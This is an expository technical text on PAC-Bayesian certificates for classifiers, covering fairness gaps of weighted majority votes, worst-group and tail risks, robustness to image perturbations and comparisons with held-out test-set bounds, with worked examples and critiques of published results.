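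The lower limit is positive only if t is above 1 − G↓, which is 0.917 here. With a categorical posterior, t can exceed 2/3 only if one voter has more than half of the weight and so decides every vote alone. Otherwise, some split of the voters puts at most two thirds of the weight on the heavier side. So if no single voter decides the vote, the lower limit is 0 in any group where the average voter is wrong less than a third of the time.

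The bound improves on the factor of two when there are few voters. For the three voters above, t = 2/3, and with true risks in place of estimates the certificate is 0.15, which is the vote's actual gap. A Dirichlet posterior with parameters (20, 20, 20) improves the bound further, giving t = 0.996 even though no voter has a majority. The vote's certificate is then almost the same as the randomised classifier's.

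A Gaussian posterior has a second constant, c, which is the largest possible value of i. Before negative limits are replaced, the certificate is (g + c − t)/(c + t − 1). With 100 equal means, t is one half and this expression is at least 1.

The single-draw bound can avoid the partition problem. Its proof applies to each group separately and uses the vote's own measured error rate in that group. A lender could draw one set of weights from the posterior, keep it, and invert the binary kl in both groups to get upper and lower limits. If the log-ratio of the two densities at the drawn weights is 5 and the vote has the loan example's measured error rates, the certificate is 0.077, with δ/2 for each group. This certificate would not depend on how evenly the weights can split, but it covers only weights drawn at random.

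### Training a vote on its fairness certificate

Bastian and colleagues turn the bound into a self-bounding algorithm. Its objective is

(1 − λ) · (certificate for the error) + λ · (certificate for the gap),

where the user chooses λ between 0 and 1. The certificate for the error uses half of δ. The other half is divided among the four group limits, so each has a failure probability of δ/8.

As with error, the partition problem rules out gradient descent on the vote's objective, so the algorithm first minimises the same weighted sum for the randomised classifier. It then concentrates the weights with the three adjustment steps that Leblanc and Germain use for error, continuing each step while the vote's objective keeps falling.

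Concentration lowers the fairness term more than it lowers the error term. Raising t from 0.5 to 1 halves the certificate for the error if G stays the same. In the loan example, the same change reduces the certificate for the gap by about three quarters, from 0.323 to 0.079, because the lower limit also rises.

A constant classifier, which gives everyone the same answer, has a gap of 0 under all three fairness criteria. A low gap term alone is therefore weak evidence that a classifier is useful, and the error has to be reported with it.

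### Certified and measured gaps

The experiments use four data sets and two protected attributes for each:

- Adult has 48,842 people, and the favourable label is an income above $50,000.
- COMPAS has 5,278 criminal defendants, and the favourable label is no reoffending within two years.
- German Credit has 1,000 applicants, and the favourable label is good credit.
- MEPS, a survey of medical expenditure, has 15,839 people, and the favourable label is fewer than ten medical visits.

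The voters are decision stumps with ten thresholds per feature. Bastian and colleagues train on 80% of the data, test on the other 20% and average the results over five runs. They try seven values of λ from 0 to 1 and all three families of posterior, each with a uniform prior of its own family (for Gaussian weights, a prior centred on zero). For each task they report the model with the lowest average certificate for the gap. The theorem covers every posterior under a given prior, so the choice of λ needs no correction. Because the three families have different priors, choosing among them does require a correction, but splitting δ three ways would loosen the bound only slightly.

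The table below gives the results for the deterministic vote under demographic parity, in per cent. The last two columns use race, or age for German Credit. The error columns are from the runs for gender.

| Data set | Certified error | Test error | Certified gap, gender | Test gap, gender | Certified gap, race or age | Test gap, race or age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 21.45 | 20.27 | 5.33 | 3.75 | 4.07 | 1.49 |
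| COMPAS | 40.34 | 36.34 | 24.15 | 14.92 | 27.05 | 17.01 |
| German Credit | 37.02 | 29.40 | 9.93 | 2.89 | 19.15 | 3.93 |
| MEPS | 21.90 | 15.11 | 39.80 | 4.47 | 38.85 | 6.34 |

On Adult, the certified gap by gender is 1.6 percentage points above the measured one. On COMPAS, the difference is 9.2 points, largely because the smaller gender group has about 840 training examples, compared with about 12,900 on Adult. On MEPS, the certified gap is nearly nine times the measured one. Bastian and colleagues describe their bounds as tight except for the deterministic vote on MEPS.

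Equal opportunity compares only people whose true label is positive, and this smaller sample can loosen the certificate considerably. On Adult by gender, the certified gap is 10.95% and the measured one 1.75%. Only 11% of the women in the data have high incomes, so the comparison includes only about 1,400 women from the training set. For equalized odds, the certified gap is 3.87% and the measured one 0.76%. Equalized odds weights two gaps by how common the true labels are, which Bastian and colleagues take from the sample. The certificate therefore does not account for sampling error in the label frequencies, which should matter little on Adult and more on German Credit.

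### Two rows that look swapped

Bastian and colleagues also report results for randomised classifiers. One baseline minimises the same objective but uses the triangle-inequality bound of Oneto and colleagues for the gap. In the February version's table of certificates, this baseline has a lower certified gap than the new randomised method in every case, although the new bounds are described in the accompanying discussion as tighter or about equally tight.

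German Credit by gender shows that the table cannot be right as labelled. The training set has 800 people, and the two groups make up 31% and 69% of the data, which gives about 248 and 552 training examples. The triangle-inequality bound is smallest when the measured gap and the KL divergence are both zero. At δ = 0.05 it is then

√(7.14/496) + √(7.54/1,104) = 0.120 + 0.083 = 0.203.

The baseline's certificate therefore cannot be below 20.3%, but the table gives 9.92%. Even with δ = 1, which would guarantee nothing, the formula gives 15.6%.

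The labels on the two rows are probably swapped. The row for the new randomised method lists 27.77%, which fits the baseline's formula well. A posterior with all its weight on one of 100 stumps has a KL divergence of ln 100, or 4.6. The formula's two square-root terms then add up to 25.9%, which leaves about two points for the measured gap on the training data. The measured gap on the test data is 2.89%.

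With the labels exchanged, the results also follow the pattern expected from inverting the binary kl. The improvement is large on German Credit, from 27.77% to 9.92%, where the classifier seems to refuse very few people. It is tiny on COMPAS by gender, from 12.97% to 12.91%, where the classifier is close to random guessing and the rates are near one half. The exchange does not affect the deterministic results, and the test errors and gaps in the two rows are identical. Morvant, a co-author, lists no peer-reviewed conference version of the paper in a 2026 CV. The figures below use the exchanged labels.

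### Signs that one stump decides the vote

On each data set, the deterministic vote has the same average test error, and the same standard deviation over the five runs, in all six combinations of two protected attributes and three fairness criteria. On COMPAS, for example, the error is 36.34% with a standard deviation of 1.77 points, whether the algorithm compares men with women or white people with everyone else. Trading accuracy for fairness would be unlikely to raise the error by exactly the same amount each time, so the fairness term seems to have had no effect on which vote the procedure finally selected.

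The probable reason is that the selected vote is a single stump, although Bastian and colleagues do not report the weights. The vote and the randomised classifier have the same test error and test gap on Adult by race and on German Credit by both attributes. They would match if one voter had all the weight, because a random draw would then always return that voter.

The certificates also suggest that the weight is concentrated on one or a few stumps. On Adult by race, the certified error is 21.45% for the vote and 21.44% for the randomised classifier. If the posterior is categorical, the ratio of the first to the second is 1/t, so t is above 0.999 and one stump has nearly all the weight. A Dirichlet posterior concentrated on a few stumps could also produce such a ratio.

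If the votes are single stumps, much of the theory is unnecessary, because a union bound over the fixed list of stumps would cover each stump's error rate in each group. The experiments would then show that the algorithm can certify the gap of one simple rule, but they would provide little evidence about votes that combine many stumps.

On German Credit, the vote is barely more accurate than a constant answer. Its test error is 29.4%, while always predicting good credit is wrong for 30% of the people in the data. The vote is not constant, because its measured gap is not zero, but the figures are consistent with a rule that refuses only a few applicants. The votes on the other datasets do better than a constant answer, which would be wrong for 24% of people on Adult, 47% on COMPAS and 18% on MEPS.

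### Small gaps from near coin flips

Some of the randomised classifiers have much smaller gaps than the votes but are much less accurate. The table gives the test error and then the test gap for demographic parity by gender, in per cent. The last column is a second baseline, the posterior that Oneto and colleagues define by a fixed formula rather than by minimising a certificate.

| Data set | Deterministic vote | Randomised classifier | Fixed-formula posterior |
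|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 20.27 / 3.75 | 42.64 / 0.93 | 49.60 / 0.01 |
| COMPAS | 36.34 / 14.92 | 49.41 / 2.26 | 49.82 / 0.09 |
| German Credit | 29.40 / 2.89 | 29.40 / 2.89 | 49.78 / 0.11 |
| MEPS | 15.11 / 4.47 | 16.31 / 2.42 | 49.56 / 0.02 |

Flipping a fair coin for each person would give an error rate of 50% and a gap of 0. The fixed-formula posterior has an error rate within half a percentage point of 50% on all four data sets. Its weights have probably hardly moved from their uniform starting point, so the right and wrong answers of different stumps balance out. Bastian and colleagues consider its improvements in the gap insignificant and note that they can come with a much higher error.

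The randomised classifier that minimises its own certificate behaves similarly on Adult and COMPAS. On Adult its error is 42.64%, while predicting a low income for everyone would be wrong only 24% of the time and would have no gap. Such a classifier can be selected because models are chosen for the lowest certified gap, regardless of error, and a posterior close to the prior has both a small KL term and a small measured gap.

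A voter that always predicts a low income would have beaten this classifier on both measures. If the learner had added that voter to the stumps and given it all the weight, the certified gap by gender would have been about 0.1% at δ = 0.05, compared with 4.5% for the randomised classifier. The certified gap would have been so much smaller because the refusal rate in the sample would have been exactly 1 instead of near one half.

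A lender also cannot make a nearly even vote fair by always using the majority answer. When nearly half of the weight is on each side, small differences between the groups can decide which side wins, as with the 51 and 49 voters at the start of this section. Bastian and colleagues found that the deterministic vote had a lower error and a larger gap than the randomised classifier on Adult by gender, on COMPAS and on MEPS by race. They suggest that removing the randomness is the likely cause.

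### What went wrong on MEPS

MEPS has 41 features, more than any of the other data sets, and therefore about 410 stumps. Bastian and colleagues think the three adjustment steps work less well with so many stumps. The certificates also vary widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 12.4 percentage points for the gap by gender.

The published figures suggest a second problem, which has an easy remedy. For equalized odds and equal opportunity by race, the randomised classifier has the same test error as the vote, 15.11%, and a certified error of 17.04%. The vote's certified error is 21.46%. If both have the same G, the average value of 1/t is 21.46/17.04, which corresponds to t = 0.79. The formula (1 + g)/t − 1 then predicts the vote's certificate for the gap:

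| Criterion, by race | Randomised certificate, g | Predicted for the vote | Reported for the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equalized odds | 8.35% | 36.5% | 36.76% |
| Equal opportunity | 6.60% | 34.3% | 34.27% |

The close match suggests that the program kept negative lower limits instead of replacing them with 0. At t = 0.79, the lower limit is negative for any group whose rate is below about 21%. The vote is wrong on 15.11% of people, and 82% of people have the favourable label, so it refuses at most about 18% of those with that label. At least one group's rate for equal opportunity must then be below 21%. Replacing that group's negative limit with 0 would have lowered the equal opportunity certificate without changing the vote or weakening the guarantee.

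The low value of t is also odd, given that the randomised classifier is as accurate as the vote. Duplicate stumps could explain this. Ten thresholds on a yes-or-no feature produce ten stumps that always give the same answer. Spreading the weight over them leaves the randomised classifier's risk unchanged, but the partition problem allows half of them to be wrong and half right, although they never disagree. With ten equal weights, t would be one half.

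If duplicates are the cause, merging identical stumps before training would raise t to 1 without changing any prediction. The certificates for the two gaps by race would then fall from 36.76% and 34.27% to roughly the randomised values of 8.35% and 6.60%.

### More than two groups or labels

Bastian and colleagues compare two groups and leave attributes with more values to future work. In their experiments, they reduce race to white and non-white. Merging groups in this way can hide differences between them. If a classifier refuses 30% of one group and 70% of another group of the same size, it refuses 50% of the two combined, so the gap between the merged group and a third group with a 50% refusal rate is 0.

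The bound extends easily to more than two groups. A learner can compute an interval for each of k groups, each with failure probability δ/k, and subtract the smallest lower limit from the largest upper limit. The logarithmic term grows only slightly, but each additional group divides the sample further, and a very small group can make the bound vacuous.

The problem is harder with more than two labels, because the vote can be right even when most of the weight is on wrong voters. For upper limits on the risk, Leblanc and Germain count every such case as a mistake, which is safe because it can only overstate the risk. Bounding the gap also requires a lower limit on the risk, and overstating the risk is not safe there. Suppose the vote is always right in one group, with 70% of the weight on wrong voters, and always wrong in the other. This way of counting gives both groups a risk of 1 and therefore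 a gap of 0, while the actual gap is 1.

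## Bounding the risk of the worst-served group, tail losses and attacked inputs

The quantities bounded so far are averages of a loss between 0 and 1, which the Seeger-Maurer theorem covers, or differences between two such averages. The risk of the worst-served group and the mean loss on the worst tenth of examples are harder to bound, because which group or examples are worst depends on the classifier. A table of error types contains many averages, which a user may want to bound at the same time. The error of a classifier under attack is a single average, but computing it requires finding the most damaging change to each input.

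Unlike the gap, the worst group's risk does not fall when a lender makes more mistakes in the better-served group.

### Worst cases over limited reweightings

Atbir, Cherfaoui and colleagues (2025), in *PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures*, define a family of measures that runs from the average risk to the risk of the worst group. Each group g has a reference weight r_g, such as its share of the data. The measure is the largest weighted average of the group risks,

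M(h) = max Σ q_g R_g(h),

over all weights q that add up to one and satisfy two limits:

- No weight grows by more than a factor of 1/α, so q_g ≤ r_g/α, with α between 0 and 1.
- The weights stay close to the reference overall, so Σ r_g f(q_g/r_g) ≤ β. Here f is a convex function with f(1) = 0, and the sum is called an f-divergence. Choosing f(x) = x ln x gives the KL divergence.

Without the second limit, M is the conditional value at risk (CVaR). If every example is its own group and all have equal reference weights, the CVaR is the mean of the worst fraction α of the losses.

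Suppose a lender has 10,000 applicants in three groups of 7,000, 2,500 and 500, with error rates of 0.08, 0.12 and 0.20. With the groups' shares as reference weights, the average error rate is 0.096. At α = 0.1, the smallest group's weight can rise from 0.05 to 0.5. The next-worst group gets the other half, so the CVaR is 0.16. Adding the second limit, a KL divergence of at most 0.5, lowers the value to 0.134. At α = 0.05, the smallest group can get all the weight, so the CVaR equals its error rate of 0.20.

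### A bound for all reweightings

For K groups with n_g examples each, the single-draw bound states that, with probability at least 1−δ, either M(h) is no larger than its measured value M̂(h) or

kl( M̂(h) ‖ M(h) ) ≤ Σ r_g [ P + ln(2K√n_g/δ) ] / (α n_g).

P is the log-ratio of the posterior density to the prior density at the drawn hypothesis, or zero if that log-ratio is negative. The proof applies the single-draw theorem to each group with failure probability δ/K. The binary kl is convex, so for any weights q, the kl between the two weighted averages is at most the weighted average of the groups' kls. Finally, each q_g is at most r_g/α, which gives the right-hand side.

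If r_g is the group's share of the sample, then r_g/n_g is 1/n and the right-hand side becomes

[ K·P + Σ ln(2K√n_g/δ) ] / (αn).

A small group then does not loosen the bound much, but a large number of groups does. With one example per group, K equals n and the penalty no longer shrinks as data accumulate. With equal reference weights, the smallest group dominates instead. In the lender's example, with P = 5 and δ = 0.05, equal weights make the right-hand side 2.7 times as large.

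Atbir and colleagues also give a version for randomised classifiers, with KL(ρ‖π) as P, but they state it too strongly. They present it as a bound on the average of each classifier's own worst case, while the proof uses the same weights q for every classifier. The pair of opposite classifiers from the section on randomised gaps, each always wrong in one group and always right in the other, is a counterexample to the stated bound. With two groups of 5,000, equal weights throughout and α = 1/2, each classifier has M = 1, so the average is 1, yet the bound gives 0.542. The proof does support a bound on the worst reweighted average of the randomised classifier's group risks, which is 0.5 here. The single-draw version is unaffected.

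The same proof also gives a simpler and tighter bound. Its first step puts an upper limit on every group's risk, and the learner can compute the worst reweighting of those limits directly. The result is never looser than the published bound, because the remaining steps of the proof only add slack. The table compares the two bounds for the lender's CVaR, again with P = 5 and δ = 0.05.

| α | Measured value | Published bound | Worst reweighting of the group limits |
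|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.096 | 0.125 | 0.123 |
| 0.5 | 0.112 | 0.156 | 0.148 |
| 0.1 | 0.160 | 0.281 | 0.228 |
| 0.05 | 0.200 | 0.388 | 0.300 |

For the plain average in the first row, the ordinary theorem gives 0.112. The rest of the increase comes from covering the three groups separately.

### Tail losses of single examples

When every example is its own group and the loss is zero-one, the CVaR is the error rate divided by α, capped at 1. For example, if a classifier is wrong on 2% of examples, the worst tenth contains all of its mistakes and has a mean loss of 0.2. Dividing an ordinary upper bound on the error rate by α therefore bounds the CVaR too. The CVaR adds information only for graded losses, such as one that depends on the probability the classifier gave to the right label.

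Mhammedi, Guedj and Williamson (2020), in *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk*, bound the CVaR of the randomised classifier's average loss. Let C be the true value, Ĉ the measured one, and L = ln( 2⌈log₂(n/α)⌉/δ ), where the brackets mean rounding up. With probability at least 1−δ, for all posteriors,

C ≤ Ĉ + 2Ĉ( √(L/(2αn)) + L/(3αn) ) + √( 27Ĉ(KL(ρ‖π) + L)/(5αn) ) + 27(KL(ρ‖π) + L)/(5αn).

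Every term with a square root contains Ĉ, so the bound tightens quickly when the measured tail loss is small, as the kl form does for error. With n = 10,000, α = 0.1, KL(ρ‖π) = 5 and δ = 0.05, the bound exceeds Ĉ by 0.062 when Ĉ is 0 and by 0.181 when Ĉ is 0.16.

The constants in the specialised bound are so large that a cruder argument can give a tighter one. A non-negative loss has a CVaR of at most its mean divided by α. Suppose α = 0.1, the worst tenth of the examples has a mean loss of 0.16, and the others have none. The overall mean is then 0.016, and the Seeger-Maurer theorem bounds the expected loss by 0.0234. The CVaR is therefore at most 0.234, compared with 0.341 from the specialised bound. The cruder bound is loose when the loss is spread over many examples.

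Atbir and colleagues have their own bound for this case, which covers the whole constrained family. Replacing one example changes the measured value by at most 1/(αn), and a standard inequality for such functions then limits its deviation from its average. For a single draw and a λ > 0 fixed in advance, the deviation is at most

(1/α) · √( [ (1 + 1/λ)·P + ln(2(λ+1)/δ) ] / 2n ).

In the same setting, with P = 5 and λ = 1, this allowance is 0.268 whatever the measured CVaR, so it is smaller than Mhammedi and colleagues' only when the measured CVaR is above about 0.4.

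The two bounds also have different targets. Atbir and colleagues bound the average CVaR of fresh samples of the same size, which can be lower than the true CVaR but never higher. If each sample has only one example, for instance, its CVaR is that example's loss, so the average is the ordinary mean loss. The difference shrinks as samples grow, but an upper bound on this average is not strictly an upper bound on the true CVaR.

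### Experiments with unequal classes

Atbir and colleagues tested their bounds on 19 data sets, using the true labels as groups and leaving groups of people to future work. Their main results cover the four data sets with the most unequal class sizes. In Mammography, for example, the rarer of the two classes makes up about 2% of the 11,183 examples.

They used 80% of each data set for training and split that into two halves. On the first half, they trained neural networks with two hidden layers of 128 units, which they used as the centres of Gaussian priors. They used the second half to select a prior, learn the posterior and compute the certificate. Choosing among 60 priors (20 rounds of training at each of three learning rates) replaces δ with δ/60. The loss was a cross-entropy scaled to lie between 0 and 1. They repeated each experiment three times.

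The published certificates appear only in charts, but the formulas give the allowance for sampling error. The next table shows this allowance for Mammography with P = 0, the lowest possible penalty.

| α | Classes as groups | Single examples as groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.511 | 3.078 |
| 0.1 | 0.162 | 0.308 |
| 0.3 | 0.093 | 0.103 |
| 0.5 | 0.072 | 0.062 |
| 0.9 | 0.054 | 0.034 |

Atbir and colleagues report results that match this. The version with classes gave the lowest certificates for α up to 0.3 and remained competitive above that. Their bound for single examples was generally tighter than Mhammedi and colleagues' bound, or very close to it. They estimated the older bound from one sampled network, although that bound applies to an average over the posterior.

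The rare Mammography class can receive all the weight only at α = 0.01, where the allowance is 0.511. A separate bound for that class, computed from its roughly 89 examples, would have an allowance of 0.245.

Setting α = 1 always gives the lowest certificate, so the lowest certificate is a poor guide to choosing α. Atbir and colleagues therefore also report the F-score, which combines the share of a class's members that the classifier finds with the share of its detections that are correct. The best F-score and the lowest certificate came from different values of α in 68 of 76 comparisons. Training with classes as groups gave the best F-score on the four most unequal data sets and on nine of the other fifteen.

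Half of those 76 comparisons use a second measure, with f(x) = x ln x and β = ln(1/α), but this measure is also the CVaR. The KL divergence between q and r is an average of ln(q_g/r_g), and the first limit already keeps each of those logarithms at or below ln(1/α), so the second limit rules out nothing more. The second measure's similar results therefore don't confirm that the bounds work beyond the CVaR, though Atbir and colleagues interpret them that way.

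The experiments also provide little evidence about the effect of minimising the bound. Training the posterior used a learning rate of 10⁻⁸ and ten passes over the data in batches of 256. On Mammography that is about 180 steps, which can move each parameter by roughly two millionths. The random noise in the posterior has a standard deviation of one thousandth, so the posterior was almost the same as the prior. The differences in F-score probably come from training the prior, which minimised the same risk measure without the penalty.

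In a test on artificial data, the certificates approached the measured values as the sample grew from 100 to 100,000, even when one class stayed at 50 examples. If the reference weights were the class shares, this is weaker evidence that the certificates work well for small classes. The small class's weight in the measure cannot exceed its share divided by α, and that share shrinks as the other class grows, so the class eventually has almost no effect on the measure.

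### Votes under attack

An attacker can sometimes change a classifier's answer by altering an image too slightly for people to notice. The usual measure of robustness is the robust risk, the probability that at least one allowed change to a new input makes the classifier wrong. A change is allowed if its size, in a chosen norm, is at most b.

For a fixed classifier, the robust risk is the average of a loss that is 1 if at least one allowed change to the input makes the classifier wrong, so the Seeger-Maurer theorem applies. The factor of two also carries over, so the vote's robust risk is at most twice the average robust risk of its voters. With decision stumps, a learner can compute the loss exactly, because a stump uses one feature and an attacker can change that feature by at most b.

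For more complex classifiers, finding the worst change is usually intractable, and practical attacks only approximate it. A certificate based on an attack that misses some damaging changes would be too low. Viallard, Vidot and colleagues (2021), in *A PAC-Bayes Analysis of Adversarial Robustness*, therefore replaced the worst change with random ones. For each example, a distribution over changes supplies either one draw or k draws:

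- The averaged risk is the probability that one random change makes the vote wrong.
- The averaged-max risk is the probability that at least one of k random changes does.

If 1% of the random changes fool the vote on some image, that image adds 0.01 to the averaged risk, 0.63 to the averaged-max risk with k = 100, and 1 to the robust risk. The averaged-max risk rises with k and always lies between the averaged risk and the robust risk. An upper bound on either of the new risks is therefore not an upper bound on the robust risk.

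The bound for the averaged risk limits the average error A(ρ) of the voters on changed inputs:

kl( Â(ρ) ‖ A(ρ) ) ≤ [ KL(ρ‖π) + ln((n+1)/δ) ] / n.

Doubling the upper limit on A(ρ) gives a certificate for the vote. Using more changes per image does not tighten the bound, because changes to the same image are not independent. Viallard and colleagues derived the inequality from a theorem for dependent data, but the standard theorem gives a tighter one, with ln(2√n/δ) in place of ln((n+1)/δ). The standard theorem applies because the average loss over the k changes to an image is a single loss between 0 and 1, and different images are independent.

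For the averaged-max risk, each voter's loss is its highest loss over the k changes. The bound has the square-root form,

A_max(ρ) ≤ Â_max(ρ) + √( [ KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√n/δ) ] / 2n ),

and again the learner doubles the result. Different voters may have different worst changes, so this can be much higher than the vote's own risk. Computing it also requires every voter's loss on every change. Viallard and colleagues gave a looser version that is easier to minimise, with an extra term for how much the voters' worst changes differ.

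### Certified and measured robustness in 2021

The experiments tested votes of small decision trees on pairs of classes from two image data sets. They used about 7,000 images to train the trees and the prior, 5,000 to learn the weights and compute the certificate, and about 2,000 for testing. Two attacks, projected gradient descent (PGD) and the iterative fast gradient sign method (IFGSM), changed the images through repeated small steps that increase the classifier's loss. To get a distribution of changes, Viallard and colleagues attacked the vote with the prior weights and added 100 samples of slight random noise to the result.

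These are their results for telling handwritten ones from sevens, with decision trees that give yes-or-no answers. The defence is the kind of change applied to the training images, and the last column gives the error under the ordinary attack without the added noise.

| Defence | Attack | Averaged risk | Certificate | Error under the ordinary attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | PGD | 0.263 | 0.577 | 0.245 |
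| Random noise | PGD | 0.151 | 0.355 | 0.151 |
| PGD | PGD | 0.021 | 0.065 | 0.028 |
| IFGSM | PGD | 0.033 | 0.086 | 0.040 |
| Random noise | IFGSM | 0.031 | 0.088 | 0.063 |
| IFGSM | IFGSM | 0.013 | 0.039 | 0.021 |

The certificates are two to three times the averaged risk, as expected from the factor of two. Training on attacked images lowered both the risk and the certificate far more than training on random noise did.

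Every certificate is also above the error under the ordinary attack, but the theorem covers only changes drawn from the chosen distribution. That distribution comes from attacking the prior vote, so a stronger attack on the final vote could push the error above the certificate. In the row with random noise against IFGSM, the error under the ordinary attack is already twice the averaged risk, and the certificate stays above it only because the bound is loose. The theorem therefore does not support Viallard and colleagues' conclusion that their bounds give useful guarantees for the robust risk too.

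In the first row, the averaged risk is higher than the error under the ordinary attack, although it cannot exceed the true robust risk. Either the ordinary attack missed some damaging changes or the added noise pushed some changes slightly over the size limit.

Certificates for the averaged-max risk were higher. With PGD as both defence and attack, the certificate was 0.137 and the measured risk 0.025. With no attack or defence, the certificate was still 0.099, although the vote's error was only 0.005. The square-root form accounts for at least 0.056 of that 0.099, so inverting the binary kl would have given a lower certificate. The looser version worked only with yes-or-no trees. Trees with graded answers had similar measured risks under attack, but the extra term pushed all their certificates above 1.

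### Several error types at once

A confusion matrix lists, for each true label, how often a classifier gives each possible answer. With ten digits it has 90 kinds of mistake, and a low overall error can hide a high rate in one of them. Morvant, Koço and Ralaivola (2012), in *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Bound on Confusion Matrix for Multi-Class Classification*, used concentration inequalities for random matrices to bound this table for the randomised classifier. Their result has the form

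true confusion risk ≤ empirical confusion risk + a term set by the number of training examples in each class.

A union bound is a simple alternative. Each entry is an average over the examples of one class, so the Seeger-Maurer theorem covers it, and dividing δ among 90 entries adds only ln 90, or 4.5, to each numerator. But the union bound treats the entries as if they could all be wrong in their worst directions at once.

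Adams, Shawe-Taylor and Guedj (2024), in *Controlling Multiple Errors Simultaneously with a PAC-Bayes Bound*, avoid that assumption. They sort every outcome into one of m types and bound the KL divergence between the measured and true probabilities of the types. The key inequality has the form

Σ p̂_j ln(p̂_j/p_j) ≤ [ KL(ρ‖π) + ln(c/δ) ] / n,

where p̂_j and p_j are the measured and true probabilities of type j under the randomised classifier, and c depends on n and m. The proof of the Seeger-Maurer theorem carries over, with counts of m outcomes in place of counts of errors. *Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote* credits earlier theorems for any number of outcomes to Seeger (2003) and to Seldin and Tishby (2010).

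The inequality bounds the probabilities of all the error types jointly, so it covers every weighting of them. A lender can decide after training that a bad loan costs five times as much as a wrongly refused one, and compute a new bound for that weighting. The new bound holds on the same event as the original inequality, so it needs no further correction.

It can also give a fairness bound if the types record group membership. Demographic parity needs four types, refused or approved in each of two groups. The certificate is the largest gap in refusal rates among all sets of true probabilities that satisfy the inequality. In the earlier loan example, groups of 2,000 and 8,000 had refusal rates of 0.39 and 0.55. With n = 10,000 and four types, the moment calculation from the first section gives a c of about 640,000. At KL(ρ‖π) = 5 and δ = 0.05, the certificate is then just under 0.24, compared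 with 0.244 from separate limits for each group. The larger c loosens the joint bound, but ruling out the case where both groups' rates are at their extremes tightens it by slightly more.

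## Comparing these certificates with a held-out test set

The KL term in a PAC-Bayesian bound loosens the bound to account for testing a classifier on the same examples used to train it. A developer can avoid this term by keeping some labelled examples out of training and counting the classifier's errors on those.

### Counting errors

Suppose the finished classifier makes k errors on m held-out examples. It does not depend on those examples, so the number of errors follows a binomial distribution set by m and the true risk. The upper limit on the risk is the largest p for which k or fewer errors would still have a probability of at least δ:

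Σ C(m,i) p^i (1−p)^(m−i) ≥ δ, summed over i from 0 to k.

This is the binomial tail bound. It has nothing to do with the binomial method for votes, which draws N voters. Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021), in *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, credit it to John Langford and set it beside a simpler version, the Chernoff bound:

kl( k/m ‖ R(h) ) ≤ ln(1/δ)/m.

The Chernoff bound is the Seeger-Maurer theorem without the KL(ρ‖π) term or the factor 2√n. When there are no test errors, it gives the same limit as the binomial tail, about 3/m at δ = 0.05, but otherwise it is looser. Neither test-set bound depends on how the classifier works, so both can bound a weighted vote's error rate directly, without a factor of two.

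Bastian and colleagues held out 20% of 32,561 people from the Adult dataset, or about 6,512. Their most accurate vote was wrong on an average of 16.21% of the held-out people over ten runs, which would be 1,056 errors in a single run. For that many errors, the binomial tail gives an upper limit of 17.0% on the true error rate at 95% confidence, and the Chernoff bound gives 17.3%. The PAC-Bayesian certificate for this vote is 41.04%, and the certificates for the same data range from 24.82% to 53.27%.

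Training on the held-out people as well would not have closed the gap. A PAC-Bayesian bound that covered whole votes directly, used all 32,561 people and had the same error of 16.21% would need a KL term below about 6 to match 17.3%. That is very small for a distribution over more than a thousand stumps, and even a KL term of zero would give a certificate of 17.1%.

The main drawback of holding data out is that the classifier learns from fewer examples. In the running example, with 10,000 examples, an error rate of 0.10 and a KL term of 5, the PAC-Bayesian certificate was 0.116. Holding out 2,000 examples gives a certificate of 0.112 if the error rate stays at 0.10. That advantage disappears if training on the remaining 8,000 raises the error rate by about 0.4 percentage points. With a KL term of 50, the error rate would have to rise by more than two percentage points for the advantage to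 disappear.

Developers often avoid this loss by retraining on all the data after measuring the error. The retrained classifier is probably better, but the certificate applies only to the earlier one.

### Two groups, and very small ones

To bound the gap between two groups, the developer computes an upper and a lower limit for each group's rate and subtracts them as in the earlier sections. The bound is valid if the upper limit holds for the group with the higher true rate and the lower limit holds for the other group. Each limit can therefore have a failure probability of δ/2, even though the developer does not know which group has the higher true rate.

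In the loan example, holding out a fifth of the applicants leaves 400 people from the smaller group and 1,600 from the larger one. If their error rates are 0.12 and 0.10, the smaller group's true rate is at most 0.156 and the larger group's is at least 0.086, so the gap is at most 0.070. The PAC-Bayesian certificate from all 10,000 applicants was 0.077 for the randomised classifier and 0.323 for a vote with many small weights. A held-out sample improves less on the PAC-Bayesian certificate where that certificate is already tight, as with the gap by gender on Adult.

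Neither method works for very small groups. In the next table, both groups have a measured error rate of 0.10, so the measured gap is 0. The larger group always has 8,000 members, and the PAC-Bayesian column is for a randomised classifier with a KL term of 5.

| Size of the smaller group | Members held out | Held-out certificate for the gap | PAC-Bayesian certificate, all data |
|---|---|---|---|
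| 50 | 10 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| 150 | 30 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 500 | 100 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 2,000 | 400 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

With 50 people in the smaller group, we can't distinguish a classifier that treats both groups alike from one that errs three or four times as often in that group. Using all 50 to compute the PAC-Bayesian bound hardly helps, because the bound's constants offset most of the gain from the extra people. The remedy is to collect more data from that group.

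### Thirty or sixty examples

Held-out bounds should be weakest when data are so scarce that every example matters for training. Foong and colleagues tested this with data sets of 30 and 60 examples. Each input was a number between −2 and 2, and its label was the sign of a smooth random function.

Foong and colleagues wanted to know how tight each bound could be under ideal conditions, so they optimised nearly everything. They trained neural networks on 80,000 such tasks to turn a small data set into a prior and a posterior that minimise the PAC-Bayesian certificate. In one version, the network also learned the function that compares empirical and true risk, replacing the binary kl. They trained other networks to produce classifiers that minimise held-out error. They then averaged the certificates over 1,024 new tasks, with δ = 0.1, and varied the share of each data set used for training,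 or for learning the prior, from 0 to 0.8.

The binomial tail gave the lowest certificates, with 40% of the examples used for training and 60% for testing. The best PAC-Bayesian bounds were slightly tighter than any Chernoff bound but looser than the binomial tail. The standard kl form was the loosest.

A calculation with 30 examples shows why. The term ln(2√n) is 2.39, slightly more than the 2.30 from the confidence level. With no training errors and a KL term of 1, the theorem gives a certificate of 0.173, compared with 0.104 without the ln(2√n) term. Holding out 18 of the 30 examples gives a certificate of 0.120 if the classifier makes no errors on them. If it makes one error, the certificate rises to 0.20 with the binomial tail or 0.24 with the Chernoff bound.

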